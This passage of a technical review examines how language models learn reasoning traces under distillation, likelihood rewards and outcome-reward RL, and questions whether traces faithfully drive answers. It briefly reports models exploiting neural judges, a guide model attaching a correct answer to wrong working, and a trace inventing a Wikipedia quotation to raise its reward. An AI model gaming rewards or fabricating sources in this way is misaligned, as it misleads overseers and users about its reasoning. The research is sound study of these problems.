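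Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the hint in the prompt. That may be right, but EKLAV also deletes a lot of text. Training Qwen3-8B this way took 31.6% less computation than copying, which they attribute to the sentences the filter removed, all from the first half of the trace. If the two halves are about equally long, the first half makes up less than half of the training text, which also includes the query, the passage and the second half, so the filter must have deleted more than 60% of the first half. The benefit could come from dropping most of the teacher's early reasoning rather than from the remainder that became the hint. A run with neither the first half nor a hint would distinguish between these explanations.

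It is also puzzling that either change matters this much, because in both set-ups the teacher's unfiltered second half, which often contains the verdict, comes directly before the answer the student has to predict. The masking-only result is a single score from one model, so its small deficit against copying could be chance, but the 3.9-point gap to EKLAV is harder to explain that way.

For passage ranking, Singh and colleagues report no BRIGHT score for the untrained models or for training on answers only. *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers-only comparison for Qwen2.5 models trained on the same *Rank1* data. The model with seven billion weights scored 31.0 on BRIGHT when trained on answers only and 27.8 when trained to copy the teacher's reasoning. The two smaller models also scored higher with answers-only training, by 1.0 and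 3.4 points. The models and settings differ, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the table, but the gaps are about as large as EKLAV's. A developer who only wants better passage rankings might get the same benefit by leaving out the teacher's reasoning, though the student would then write no trace.

Jedidi and colleagues also suggest that copying hurts because ranking needs graded scores, and reasoning toward a verdict pushes the score to one end. In one example, the query is about how to help a jammed finger, and the passage compares jammed with broken fingers and mentions a splint in passing. The answers-only model scored the passage 0.374. The copying model wrote that it was "somewhat relevant", but answered "true" and scored it 0.999. When the researchers averaged the scores from eight traces, which restores some intermediate values, the copying model improved from 27.8 to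 30.7.

### Tables, and the responses that contain no ranking

For tables, Singh and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen3-8B and three trained versions on eight benchmarks. Four are related to the training data (in-domain), and the other four are held out.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Answers only | Copying | EKLAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQA | 69.5 | 71.4 | 72.1 | 73.8 |
| TAT-QA | 50.5 | 49.6 | 52.0 | 54.6 |
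| TabFact | 60.0 | 62.2 | 66.6 | 68.9 |
| NQ-Tables | 72.1 | 68.9 | 74.7 | 72.2 |
| AITQA (held out) | 77.0 | 68.2 | 88.3 | 86.0 |
| FeTaQA (held out) | 89.6 | 91.4 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| OTT-QA (held out) | 81.3 | 88.3 | 83.2 | 90.3 |
| OpenWikiTables (held out) | 88.7 | 92.0 | 90.3 | 93.8 |

EKLAV beat answers-only training on all eight benchmarks. The two versions have the same targets and differ only in whether the teacher's trace is in the prompt, so this is the best evidence in the experiment that seeing the trace teaches the student something. The size of the benefit is less clear, because EKLAV's average lead of 5.5 points on the held-out benchmarks comes mostly from AITQA, a set of airline-industry tables where answers-only training did worse than no training. On the other three, the lead averages 1.5 points.

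EKLAV beat copying on three of the four in-domain benchmarks, by an average of 1.0 point, and on three of the four held-out ones, by an average of 3.0 points. Singh and colleagues see the larger held-out gain as a sign that copying ties a student to surface patterns in its training data. They add that part of the gain comes from how responses are scored. A query scores zero if a program can't find the ranked list in the response, and this happened far more often with copying.

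If a share $u$ of the queries fail, the average score on the rest is the reported score divided by $1-u$. The next table gives this average for both methods and for a later run in which Singh and colleagues doubled the copying model's token limit from 8,192 to 16,384.

| Benchmark | No readable ranking: copying | No readable ranking: EKLAV | Score on the rest: copying | Score on the rest: EKLAV | Copying with double the limit, all queries |
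|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 72.1 | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| TAT-QA | 6.4% | 0.0% | 55.6 | 54.6 | 53.5 |
| TabFact | 3.9% | 0.3% | 69.3 | 69.1 | 65.9 |
| NQ-Tables | 2.8% | 2.3% | 76.9 | 73.9 | 77.3 |
| AITQA | 2.3% | 2.5% | 90.3 | 88.2 | – |
| FeTaQA | 8.3% | 0.0% | 96.0 | 92.0 | – |
| OTT-QA | 14.5% | 0.1% | 97.3 | 90.4 | – |
| OpenWikiTables | 8.6% | 0.1% | 98.8 | 93.9 | – |

When the copying model produced a ranking, it scored higher than EKLAV on seven of the eight benchmarks. This comparison somewhat favors copying, since the model probably failed to produce rankings for the harder queries. But EKLAV's lead on the held-out benchmarks still looks fragile under a more cautious calculation. The copying model would have matched EKLAV on FeTaQA, OTT-QA and OpenWikiTables if its failed responses had averaged 47, 49 and 41 respectively, and the untrained model averaged at least 81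 on each.

With the larger limit, copying overtook EKLAV on SQA and NQ-Tables and was 0.55 points ahead on average across the four in-domain benchmarks. Having more room to finish can't fully explain the improvement, because copying had no failures on SQA under the smaller limit and still gained three points there. The model ranks a long list of candidates in several overlapping batches, so some batches may have been cut off without the final list counting as a failure. Singh and colleagues did not try the larger limit on the held-out benchmarks, where copying failed most often. So EKLAV is clearly better at finishing within a fixed budget, but whether it ranks unfamiliar tables any better is an open question.

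### What the students write

Singh and colleagues compared the reasoning traces that two Qwen3-8B students wrote for the same 899 pairs of queries and passages. A program searched each trace for statements that the passage was or wasn't relevant.

| | Copying | EKLAV |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 312 | 198 |
| Traces with a stated verdict | 98.6% | 89.4% |
| Median position of the first verdict (0 = start, 1 = end) | 0.37 | 0.85 |
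| Verdict statements per trace | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Traces that reverse a verdict | 16.0% | 5.2% |

The EKLAV student usually goes through the evidence before giving its verdict near the end. Singh and colleagues think the copying student learned from the teacher to give its verdict early and then elaborate, which sometimes leads it to contradict itself.

Students can inherit such a habit. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics traces that the model had written with access to the correct answer. Many of these traces stated the answer within the first fifth of the reasoning. After training, the model did the same in 48.7% of its solutions to new problems, compared with 36.5% after training on traces written without access to the answer.

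The EKLAV student's lower rate of reversals is weak evidence that it is more consistent, because a trace can reverse a verdict only if it states one at least twice, and this student's traces rarely do. Both students produce roughly one trace with a reversal for every eight to ten repeated verdicts, so the EKLAV student isn't noticeably more consistent when it does return to the question.

A model that writes its verdict late may also have decided earlier. Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict a model's choice of tool from its internal activity before it had written anything. Late verdicts might still make the final score less extreme, which would fit Jedidi and colleagues' account of why copying hurts, but Singh and colleagues don't report how the scores are distributed.

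They give no figures for the untrained Qwen3-8B on these passages either, so the late verdicts could be its normal way of writing, which training to copy changed and EKLAV did not. The table task offers some support for this. On that task, they compared each student's choice of words with the untrained model's, using a measure that is zero when two distributions of words are identical. EKLAV's traces were slightly closer to the untrained model's (0.232) than the copying student's were (0.252). Training on answers only, with no trace anywhere in the text, changed the wording most (0.373).

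EKLAV's traces are not more varied than those of a student trained to copy. On the passages, 94% began with the same six words, compared with 45% for copying.

### How well the trace predicts the ranking

A shorter and tidier trace might have less to do with the answer. Singh and colleagues tested for this on the table task by asking how well one can guess the model's first choice from its trace. For every candidate table they recorded how often the trace mentioned it and how recently it had last done so. Together these two features form $F$. With $\hat{Y}$ for whether the model ranked that table first, the association is

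$$\frac{I(F;\hat{Y})}{H(\hat{Y})} = \frac{H(\hat{Y}) - H(\hat{Y}\mid F)}{H(\hat{Y})}$$

where $H(\hat{Y})$ is the uncertainty about the choice and $H(\hat{Y}\mid F)$ is what remains of it once $F$ is known. The result is 0 if the mentions reveal nothing and 1 if they settle the choice. The same calculation with the correct table in place of the model's choice gives the last column. Both rest on about 132,000 observations.

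| Qwen3-8B | Association with the model's first choice | Association with the correct table |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.373 | 0.140 |
| Answers only | 0.317 | 0.097 |
| EKLAV | 0.264 | 0.100 |
| Copying | 0.144 | 0.049 |

The association between the student's reasoning and its ranking is weakest after copying, although copying is the only method that trains the trace directly. All three kinds of training weakened this association, and EKLAV weakened it more than training on answers only. Showing the student a teacher's trace therefore did not make its reasoning more closely associated with its ranking than leaving the trace out.

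The measure is crude because it counts mentions of a table regardless of what the trace says about it. A trace that discusses every candidate equally and ends by listing the full order will score low, because the first choice gets no more mentions than the others and isn't the last one named. The copying student's responses were 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as EKLAV's on the in-domain benchmarks. If it used the extra length to discuss more tables, that alone would lower its score.

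More importantly, a strong association doesn't show that the model uses its trace to reach its answer. Suppose a question asks about an airline's fuel costs and only one table covers fuel. The model may select that table as soon as it reads the prompt and then mention it often in the trace. The mentions would predict the ranking almost perfectly, but deleting the whole trace would change nothing, because the question produced both the trace and the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* points out that reading transcripts can't rule this out, however many are read.

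Measures of agreement can also predict causal effect poorly in practice. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, recorded which internal features were active when a model answered directly and which were active when it answered after reasoning. They then removed the shared features and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Cases with above-median overlap were only 8% more likely than average to have an above-median causal effect. This overlap is the same kind of evidence as the association in the table, although it compares two sets of internal features rather than a trace's words and a ranking.

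Singh and colleagues state that their association is observational, and they did not edit any traces. Jedidi and colleagues did, replacing their copying model's trace with a fixed sentence saying that it had finished thinking. The BRIGHT score of the seven-billion-weight version rose from 27.8 to 30.8, and about a fifth of its relevance scores now fell between 0.1 and 0.9, where almost none had before. The trace had therefore been influencing the scores and, on balance, making the ranking worse.

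A ranker can also be built so that it must compute its scores through the trace's tokens. In *Re³Rank*, by Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026), one model writes a trace and a second model scores each candidate by how strongly the trace's tokens attend to it. Even this design doesn't guarantee that the trace's content affects the scores, because those tokens can also attend to the question.

EKLAV's loss does not penalize a student for ignoring the trace. *PINTO* (2022) added such a penalty to a model that answers from a generated explanation. During training, it sometimes hid the explanation or replaced some of its words, and in those cases it trained the model on noisy labels to make it less confident. If the traces already state the verdict, the same penalty might only teach the student to look for the verdict.

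### Reasoning or locating the answer

The main objection to EKLAV is that the student may only learn to find the answer in the teacher's trace. The complete trace in a table prompt usually ends with the ranking, and the verdict can appear in the unfiltered half of a passage trace, just before the student has to predict it.

Singh and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out from the results during training. They reply that the students were tested without any teacher text, so the gains must come from what the students learned to do with their own reasoning.

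The reply does show that the students learned more than how to locate an answer. On tables, EKLAV scored above the untrained model on all eight benchmarks, though only barely on NQ-Tables. But some of the gain could come from learning to stop and write the list rather than from better reasoning, because the targets consisted only of well-formed rankings and a response without one scores zero. Failure rates for the untrained model would help to settle this, but Singh and colleagues don't give them. The reply is even weaker on passages, because without a score for the untrained models we can't tell whether EKLAV improved them or only did less damage than copying.

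The loss curves suggest that the student also memorizes answers. When Qwen3-8B began its second pass through the passage data, EKLAV's training loss fell about tenfold, while its loss on examples outside the training set hardly moved. Singh and colleagues interpret this as memorizing the answers to particular examples. They consider it consistent with answers being recoverable from the context, but memorizing an answer is different from finding it in the context. A student that could always find the verdict in the trace would already have had a very low loss on the first pass, with little left to gain from memorizing. One could test directly whether the student relies on finding the verdict by reversing it in a teacher's trace, leaving the evidence unchanged, and checking whether the trained student follows the verdict or the evidence.

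Other experiments suggest that showing a model the answer during training can harm its later performance. In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with hints that the model saw only in training, and only on problems it had failed at every attempt. The hints ranged from a general description of the knowledge required to the answer itself. The more of the answer the hints gave away, the worse the model later did without them.

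Lee and colleagues found that the harm depends on the task. Their model scored 78.9% on a set of competition mathematics problems after training on traces written towards a known answer, and 95.1% after training on traces written without it. On multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, there was no loss. They conclude that the damage is confined to tasks where the answer has to be derived. Their students copied the traces, unlike EKLAV's, so the comparison is loose, but it may explain why EKLAV could do well at ranking, where the answer is chosen from candidates in the input.

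Singh and colleagues' results in mathematics fit this. An appendix summarizes 29 comparisons across five model families and seven benchmarks. EKLAV produced shorter traces than copying in 25 of them, as it had in ranking, but it was less accurate in 23. Its accuracy averaged 5.9 percentage points lower across all 29. The researchers treat this as exploratory and give neither the individual scores nor the full training details. The most likely reason for the lower accuracy is that a mathematical trace carries out the calculation that produces the answer, and copying trains the student on each step of it, unlike a loss on the answer alone.

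They suspect a similar effect within BRIGHT, where Qwen3-8B did worse with EKLAV than with copying in one domain, finding theorems relevant to a problem (41.0 against 43.4). But GLM-Z1-9B and Qwen3-14B both did about three points better with EKLAV there. Recognizing a relevant theorem doesn't require proving anything with it, so this domain is probably more like the other searches than the mathematics benchmarks.

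## Rewarding reasoning by how likely it makes the right answer

EKLAV's loss trains a student to answer from a trace it was given, but no term in the loss affects which traces the student writes itself. A standard method trains both skills using only questions and answers. It treats the trace as a latent variable, which influences the answer but doesn't appear in the data, and raises the probability of the right answer summed over every trace the model might write.

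### The two parts of the gradient

For a question $x$, its right answer $y$ and possible traces $z$, the objective is

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor in the sum is the probability that the model writes trace $z$, and the second is the probability that it then gives the right answer. The sum is the marginal likelihood.

The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of what is inside it, divided by what is inside it. Applying the product rule to each term of the sum, and writing $\nabla p$ as $p\,\nabla \log p$, gives

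$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x, y)\,\big[\nabla \log p(z \mid x) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

with

$$p(z \mid x, y) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

This last quantity, the posterior, is the fraction of attempts ending in the right answer that use trace $z$. The first term in the brackets makes the model more likely to write the trace, and the second makes it more likely to answer correctly after writing it.

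Masked fine-tuning keeps only the second term. For any one question, a filter like Mendi and Bent's, which keeps only the model's successful traces, selects them in proportion to the posterior, so at the start of training the masked loss follows the second term exactly. If the developer simply removed the mask, the same examples would supply both terms. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this result: the gradient of the log-likelihood is the average gradient of the successful attempts. (A right-or-wrong reward follows the gradient of $p(y \mid x)$ without the logarithm, which gives hard questions less weight.)

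### An example with two traces

Suppose a model writes trace A 20% of the time and trace B the other 80%. It answers correctly 90% of the time after trace A and 10% of the time after trace B. The probability of a right answer is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Trace A contributes 0.18 of that, or 69%, although the model writes it only 20% of the time.

The table gives the gradient of each objective with respect to three log-odds, assuming the log-odds can be adjusted separately. A positive number means training raises the corresponding probability.

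| Log-odds of | Full objective | Masked loss, successful own traces | Masked loss, all own traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing A rather than B | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Answering correctly after A | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Answering correctly after B | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The 0.49 is trace A's share of the right answers minus its share of the traces. Each figure below it is a trace's weight multiplied by the probability of a wrong answer after that trace, such as 0.31 × 0.9 for trace B.

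Because the weights in a real network are shared, a masked loss can still change how often the model writes A. The direct way for masked training to improve this model is to make it answer correctly after trace B, which means contradicting its own reasoning if B argues for a wrong answer. The full objective also rewards answering correctly despite a bad trace, but it rewards writing A more often as well.

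### Keeping one successful trace per question

Summing over every possible trace is infeasible, so practical methods use samples. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) introduced TRICE, an early method developed at Google. TRICE takes the model's answer from the end of its trace, so each trace is either right or wrong. The answer term then disappears, and training consists of finding traces that end in the right answer and making them more probable.

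TRICE stores one trace for each training question. At every step the model writes a new trace, which replaces the stored one if it reaches the right answer. Training then raises the probability of the stored trace. It also lowers the probability of failed attempts, and does so more strongly as the model improves. Storing traces matters most for hard questions, because if the model solves a question one time in twenty, most steps without a stored trace would have no successful trace to learn from.

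An older method, STaR, trains for many steps on a fixed set of successful traces. Phan and colleagues found that the model largely memorized these traces. On GSM8K, STaR found a successful trace for 80.2% of the training questions, while TRICE found one for 98.8%.

Phan and colleagues trained PaLM 2 by adjusting a set of vectors placed before the question, without changing the model's weights. Accuracy on GSM8K was 19.4% after training to answer directly, 58.6% after training on solutions written by people, and 74.7% with TRICE. They suggest that the human solutions did worse because a solution's wording takes far more information to specify than its steps, so training may have favored style over substance. A simpler method, which samples four traces per question and trains on the successful ones, reached 77.9% on GSM8K but did worse than TRICE on a collection of 27 other reasoning tasks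 (64.6% against 72.8%).

One design that Phan and colleagues rejected used a second model, the guide, which saw the right answer and proposed traces leading to it. In some runs the guide's traces shrank to nothing. With careful tuning they kept their length, but the guide learned to write an ordinary trace and add the right answer at the end. In one problem, someone buys a house for \$80,000 and spends \$50,000 on repairs. The guide's trace works out a loss of \$10,000 and then gives the right answer, a profit of \$70,000. The guide's text differed from what the ordinary model would have written by 0.61 nats (a unit of information) over the whole reasoning and by 42.5 nats in the final answer.

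### Using the answer's probability as the reward

TRICE works only if the model sometimes produces the right answer and a program can recognize it. Neither condition is realistic when the answer is a page of advice or a proof. But a developer who has a reference answer can append it to the model's trace and compute the answer's probability in one pass through the network.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, build a training method on this. They move the logarithm inside the sum, which gives a lower bound on the original objective:

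$$\log \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z) \;\ge\; \sum_z p(z \mid x) \log p(y \mid x, z)$$

For a trace $z$ that the model has just written, the gradient of the bound is

$$\log p(y \mid x, z)\,\nabla \log p(z \mid x) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x, z)$$

The first term is reinforcement learning with the log-probability of the right answer as the reward. The second is the masked loss on all of the model's own traces. In the two-trace example, the bound's gradient is 0.35 for writing A and 0.72 for answering correctly after B, so the bound puts more emphasis than the full objective on answering correctly after a bad trace.

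For mathematics problems with short answers, Tang and colleagues found that the second term worked best with a weight between zero and 0.01, so nearly all the learning came from changing the traces. Longer answers needed a weight of about one. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the same log-probability reward and computes it by replacing the model's answer in the finished response with the right one.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, change how the probabilities of the answer's tokens combine into a reward. Let $c_i(z)$ be the probability of the $i$-th token of the reference answer after trace $z$, and $c_i(\varnothing)$ its probability after an empty trace. The best version of their method, Native Reasoning Training, uses

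$$R(z) = \sum_i w_i\,c_i(z), \qquad w_i \propto -\log c_i(\varnothing)$$

A token that the model can already predict without reasoning has a weight close to zero, and one that is hard to predict has a large weight.

They then subtract the reward for an empty trace and set negative results to zero:

$$R'(z) = \max\big(0,\; R(z) - R(\varnothing)\big)$$

The model writes eight traces for each question, and training favors those with a higher $R'$ than the others. A trace gets no reward unless it makes the right answer more likely than it would be without a trace. If none of the eight does, the question doesn't change how the model writes traces, but it still trains the model to give the right answer.

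The method trains directly for well-formed traces through a separate loss, with a weight of 0.3, that covers the markers that open and close the reasoning block but not the text between them. The closing marker follows a trace the model has written, so the model learns to close a block that has content, unlike the empty blocks in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*. If a trace reaches the limit of 2,048 tokens, the program adds the closing marker.

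### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

Wang and colleagues started from models with only general training and used 200,000 questions with answers but no traces. They also reimplemented three earlier reward designs, including Tang and colleagues' bound, with the same baseline and marker loss. The table shows some results for Llama-3.1-8B. BBH is a set of varied reasoning tasks, and PopQA tests recall of facts.

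| Trace reward | GSM8K | BBH | PopQA | Overall, nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning on answers) | 29.0 | 38.0 | 30.3 | 46.0 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 54.0 | 40.2 | 31.0 | 49.0 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 54.3 | 35.7 | 27.7 | 48.1 |
| Average token probability | 65.0 | 41.2 | 29.3 | 50.8 |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 70.3 | 54.3 | 26.7 | 54.9 |
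| Weighted sum, as above | 76.0 | 51.0 | 31.0 | 56.2 |

The weighted sum raised the reported overall score by 10.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues describe this score as an average, but the nine published results average 43.3 for ordinary fine-tuning and 54.5 for the weighted sum, a gain of 11.2 points. Almost half of the total gain comes from GSM8K, where accuracy rose by 47 points. Recall of facts hardly changed, as one would expect if the traces help mainly with problems that require reasoning.

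The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier designs. Two of them came from work on much shorter answers, which averaged about 13 tokens or had at most seven, while the answers here averaged 416. The ranking also depends on the model, since the average token probability gave the best GSM8K score on Mistral-7B.

### Why an average lets the trace wither

Wang and colleagues tracked the traces of two Llama models during training. When the reward was the average token probability, the traces became short and repetitive, and a judge model gave samples of them low scores for coherence and accuracy. The traces stayed long and kept their quality when the reward was the geometric mean or the weighted sum.

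Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to easy tokens. Much of a long answer is predictable from the question and the preceding text, so these tokens account for most of the average probability even without reasoning. Suppose that, with an empty trace, the model gives nine tokens of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.95 each and the last, which contains the result, 0.1. A helpful trace raises the last token's probability to 0.6, but the added text interferes slightly with predicting the other nine, whose probabilities fall to 0.90.

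| Reward | Empty trace | Helpful trace | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.005 |
| Geometric mean | 0.758 | 0.864 | 0.106 |
| Weighted sum (weights scaled to add up to one) | 0.242 | 0.650 | 0.408 |

If the easy tokens' probabilities had fallen to 0.89 instead, the average would have been lower with the helpful trace than with no trace. The other two rewards would still have been clearly higher with the trace.

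The collapsed traces did surprisingly little damage to accuracy. The Llama-3.1-8B model trained on the average scored 65.0 on GSM8K, 36 points above ordinary fine-tuning and 11 below the weighted sum. Since its traces were trivial, it may have done the working in its answers, which have room for it. More than a third of the training questions are mathematics. Some of the weighted sum's gain could come from the same source. Running that model with an empty trace would show how much its accuracy depends on what it writes there.

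### Collapse with other rewards

Easy tokens can't be the whole explanation, because traces also collapse under a reward that gives hard tokens plenty of weight. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) trained two three-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, on two kinds of data: competition mathematics problems (MATH), which have short answers that a program can check, and general instructions from the Alpaca dataset and proofs, which mostly have long answers that a program can't check. The table gives the average trace length in tokens, including about five for the markers.

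| Model and data | Before training | Log-probability | Average token probability | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 327 | 299 | 320 | 314 |
| Qwen, MATH | 222 | 381 | 420 | 429 |
| Llama, proofs | 474 | 9 | 9 | 470 |
| Qwen, proofs | 226 | 5 | 10 | 225 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 134 | 14 | 9 | 59 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 84 | 17 | 15 | 17 |

On MATH, the traces were several hundred tokens long after training with each of the three rewards, and they helped Llama answer correctly. When it always chose its most probable answer, its accuracy rose from 17% to between 43% and 44% with each reward. Fine-tuning on answers without a trace gave 14%.

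On long answers, rewarding either the log-probability or the average token probability almost completely eliminated the traces. The models then predicted the reference answers about as well as models fine-tuned without reasoning. This is expected, because without a trace Tang and colleagues' gradient reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on the answer.

Rewarding the model with the probability of the whole answer preserved the traces on proofs only because the model learned nothing. Before training, Llama's perplexity on the proofs was 3.62, meaning it was about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 3.62 equally likely options. At that rate, the probability of reproducing a 100-token proof exactly is about $10^{-56}$, and differences between probabilities that small produce no usable gradient.

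Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain the collapse differently. Before training, the models predicted a reference proof better when it came directly after the question than when one of their own traces came in between. Among traces for the same question, longer ones also tended to make the answer less probable. Reinforcement learning compares traces for the same question, so it favored shorter ones until the traces had almost disappeared. On MATH, the log-probability reward also shortened the traces at first, but their length recovered, presumably because reasoning eventually made the answer more probable there.

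They tested the explanation by first applying masked fine-tuning to the model's own traces, as Mendi and Bent did, but without filtering for success. This got the model used to answering after a trace. In the reinforcement learning that followed, traces for proofs settled at 100 to 200 tokens instead of about five, which supports the explanation and is a clear benefit of masked training. But the model still predicted the proofs no better than one fine-tuned without traces. Rewarding longer traces or penalizing drift from the original model also preserved the length, but made the predictions worse.

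So the traces were not helping these models with long answers. One reason may be that a proof is already a written derivation, which leaves less for a trace to add. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that the model may also have time to reason internally while it writes a long answer. Their training was also short, and they point out that Tang and colleagues, who trained about ten times as long with larger batches, eventually got better results on proofs with traces than fine-tuning without them gave.

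With Native Reasoning Training, the model kept writing traces on long answers, perhaps partly because of the empty-trace baseline. When every trace does worse than an empty one, they all earn zero, so the shortest has no advantage. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' set-up, the least harmful trace still scored above the group's average and became more probable. The baseline isn't enough by itself, because traces collapsed when Wang and colleagues used it with the average token probability. The hard-token weights probably matter too, since they leave the model something to gain from a useful trace. Knowing how long the traces were under Wang and colleagues' own log-probability reward would help separate the two effects.

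The choice of reward also affects how closely answers follow from traces. Lowering the right answer's probability from 0.01 to 0 barely changes a reward based on the probability of the whole answer, but it enormously reduces a log-probability reward. A model trained with the log-probability reward therefore spreads its probability over several plausible answers. On MATH, Llama's perplexity on the right answers was 2.2 with the log-probability reward and 7.1 with the probability reward. This spreading lowers accuracy when the model samples its answer instead of taking the most probable one. Sampled accuracy was 35% with the log-probability reward and 41% with the probability reward. Some of the sampled answers must therefore differ from the most probable answer after the same trace.

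### What a high likelihood guarantees

The objective reaches its maximum when the model is certain to give the right answer after every trace it might write, whatever those traces contain.

If a fixed code turned every trace into a meaningless string, and the model wrote these strings and answered from them just as it did with the English, all the probabilities in the sum would stay the same, and so would the objective. Legibility therefore comes from the model's earlier training, which taught it to write English and to use English as context. A penalty for drifting from the original model helps preserve that legibility. Tang and colleagues used a very small penalty, and Wang and colleagues used none.

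The objective also doesn't require the reasoning to be correct. Phan and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a problem about the lengths of people's last names. The trained model counts five letters in "Grey" instead of four, doubles that to ten, and fails to add back two letters that the problem had taken away. The two mistakes cancel, so the model still reaches the right answer, seven. TRICE would store this trace as a success. Phan and colleagues found such cases much less often on GSM8K than on multiple-choice questions, where wrong reasoning can easily lead to the right option. They did not formally evaluate the quality of the reasoning.

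A trace can also be wrong about where its information came from. Wang and colleagues asked their models when Louis Braille died. The model fine-tuned on answers alone gave the reference answer, 1852, a probability of 31%. A model trained with a variant of the weighted sum gave it 50% after writing a trace that included a supposed quotation from Wikipedia, with dates. The model had not looked anything up, so the citation is invented even though the year is right, but Wang and colleagues present the trace as reasoning that cites evidence. The citation made the answer more probable, and the reward measures only that probability.

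The reward also depends on the reference answer's exact wording, here "Solution" followed by the year. The model trained with the geometric mean wrote a trace that correctly stated 1852 but still assigned the reference answer a probability of only 14%, perhaps because it was more likely to phrase the answer differently.

The case that this objective rewards causal use of the trace is somewhat stronger. If the right answer is equally probable after every trace, the posterior equals the model's ordinary distribution over traces and the trace term vanishes. The trace term can therefore favor one trace over another only if they differ in how probable they make the right answer. But the answer term weakens the answer's dependence on the trace whenever it teaches the model to answer correctly after a bad trace, and a model that always does so no longer depends on its trace.

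Tang and colleagues' bound adds to that pressure. It equals the original objective minus a penalty, which is zero only if every trace the model writes gives the right answer the same probability. In the two-trace example, the objective is −1.35 and the bound is −1.86. The model can close the gap by always writing trace A or by ignoring the trace when it answers. Computing the bound from several traces narrows the gap and worked better on MATH.

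Adding a reward for causal use of the trace doesn't reliably solve the problem, as Yu and colleagues found with truncation. They also tried rewarding a model when mistakes inserted into its trace changed its answer. The model explored fewer alternatives and corrected itself less, which makes sense because a model that corrects an inserted mistake loses the reward.

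## Reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer

A likelihood reward scores how probable a reference answer is. When a program can check the model's own answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers often use a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This outcome reward sets no target for the trace, but training still changes how the model writes it.

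### How the answer's score reaches the trace

In GRPO, the algorithm Mendi and Bent used, the model makes a group of $G$ attempts at a question $x$. For an attempt with reward $r$ and $T$ tokens, counting both trace and answer, the update follows

$$A\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad A=\frac{r-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage $A$ is the same for every token in the attempt. The rest is what ordinary fine-tuning would compute if the attempt were a training example with only the question masked. So training pushes the model toward its own successful attempts as if every word in them were correct, and away from its failed attempts as if every word were wrong.

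Suppose a model makes four attempts at finding 15% of 80, which is 12.

| Trace | Answer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% is 8 and 5% is 4 | 12 | +1 |
| Hmm, 10% is 9 and 5% is 3 | 12 | +1 |
| 10% is 8 and 5% is 5 | 13 | −1 |
| Hmm, 10% is 8 and 5% is 3 | 11 | −1 |

The false step "10% is 9" appears once, in a successful attempt, and gets +1. The true step "10% is 8" appears in one success and two failures, for a total of −1. This batch therefore pushes the model towards the wrong value for 10% of 80. "Hmm" gets +1 and −1, which cancel.

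Over many attempts, most such accidents average out. At the point where the model could write a step $c$, the average gradient on the logit for $c$ is, apart from the scaling by the standard deviation,

$$p(c)\,\big[P(\text{right}\mid c)-P(\text{right})\big]$$

where $P(\text{right})$ is the success rate over everything the model might write there. A step becomes more probable if right answers follow it more often than they follow the alternatives. "10% is 9" usually leads to a wrong answer, so it loses out in the long run.

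A false step or meaningless phrase that doesn't affect the answer has an average gradient of zero, so chance will make it slightly more or less common after each batch. The reward doesn't correct the wording if it drifts away from readable English.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the language reward

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an unusually pure case of this training. The company applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with only general training, without any examples of reasoning. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning between the required markers. The developers did not use another neural network to judge the reasoning, because they had found that models learn to exploit such judges.

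The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Its responses grew steadily longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how. These habits raise the chance of a right answer, so the outcome reward reinforces them.

The traces were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. GRPO penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, which might have kept the language more consistent, but DeepSeek-AI gave the penalty a very small weight (0.001). It also replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the reference drifted along with the model over the 10,400 steps of training.

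For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the developers first fine-tuned on thousands of examples with readable, conversational reasoning. They then added a reward for keeping to one language:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words of the trace in the target language}}{\text{all words of the trace}}$$

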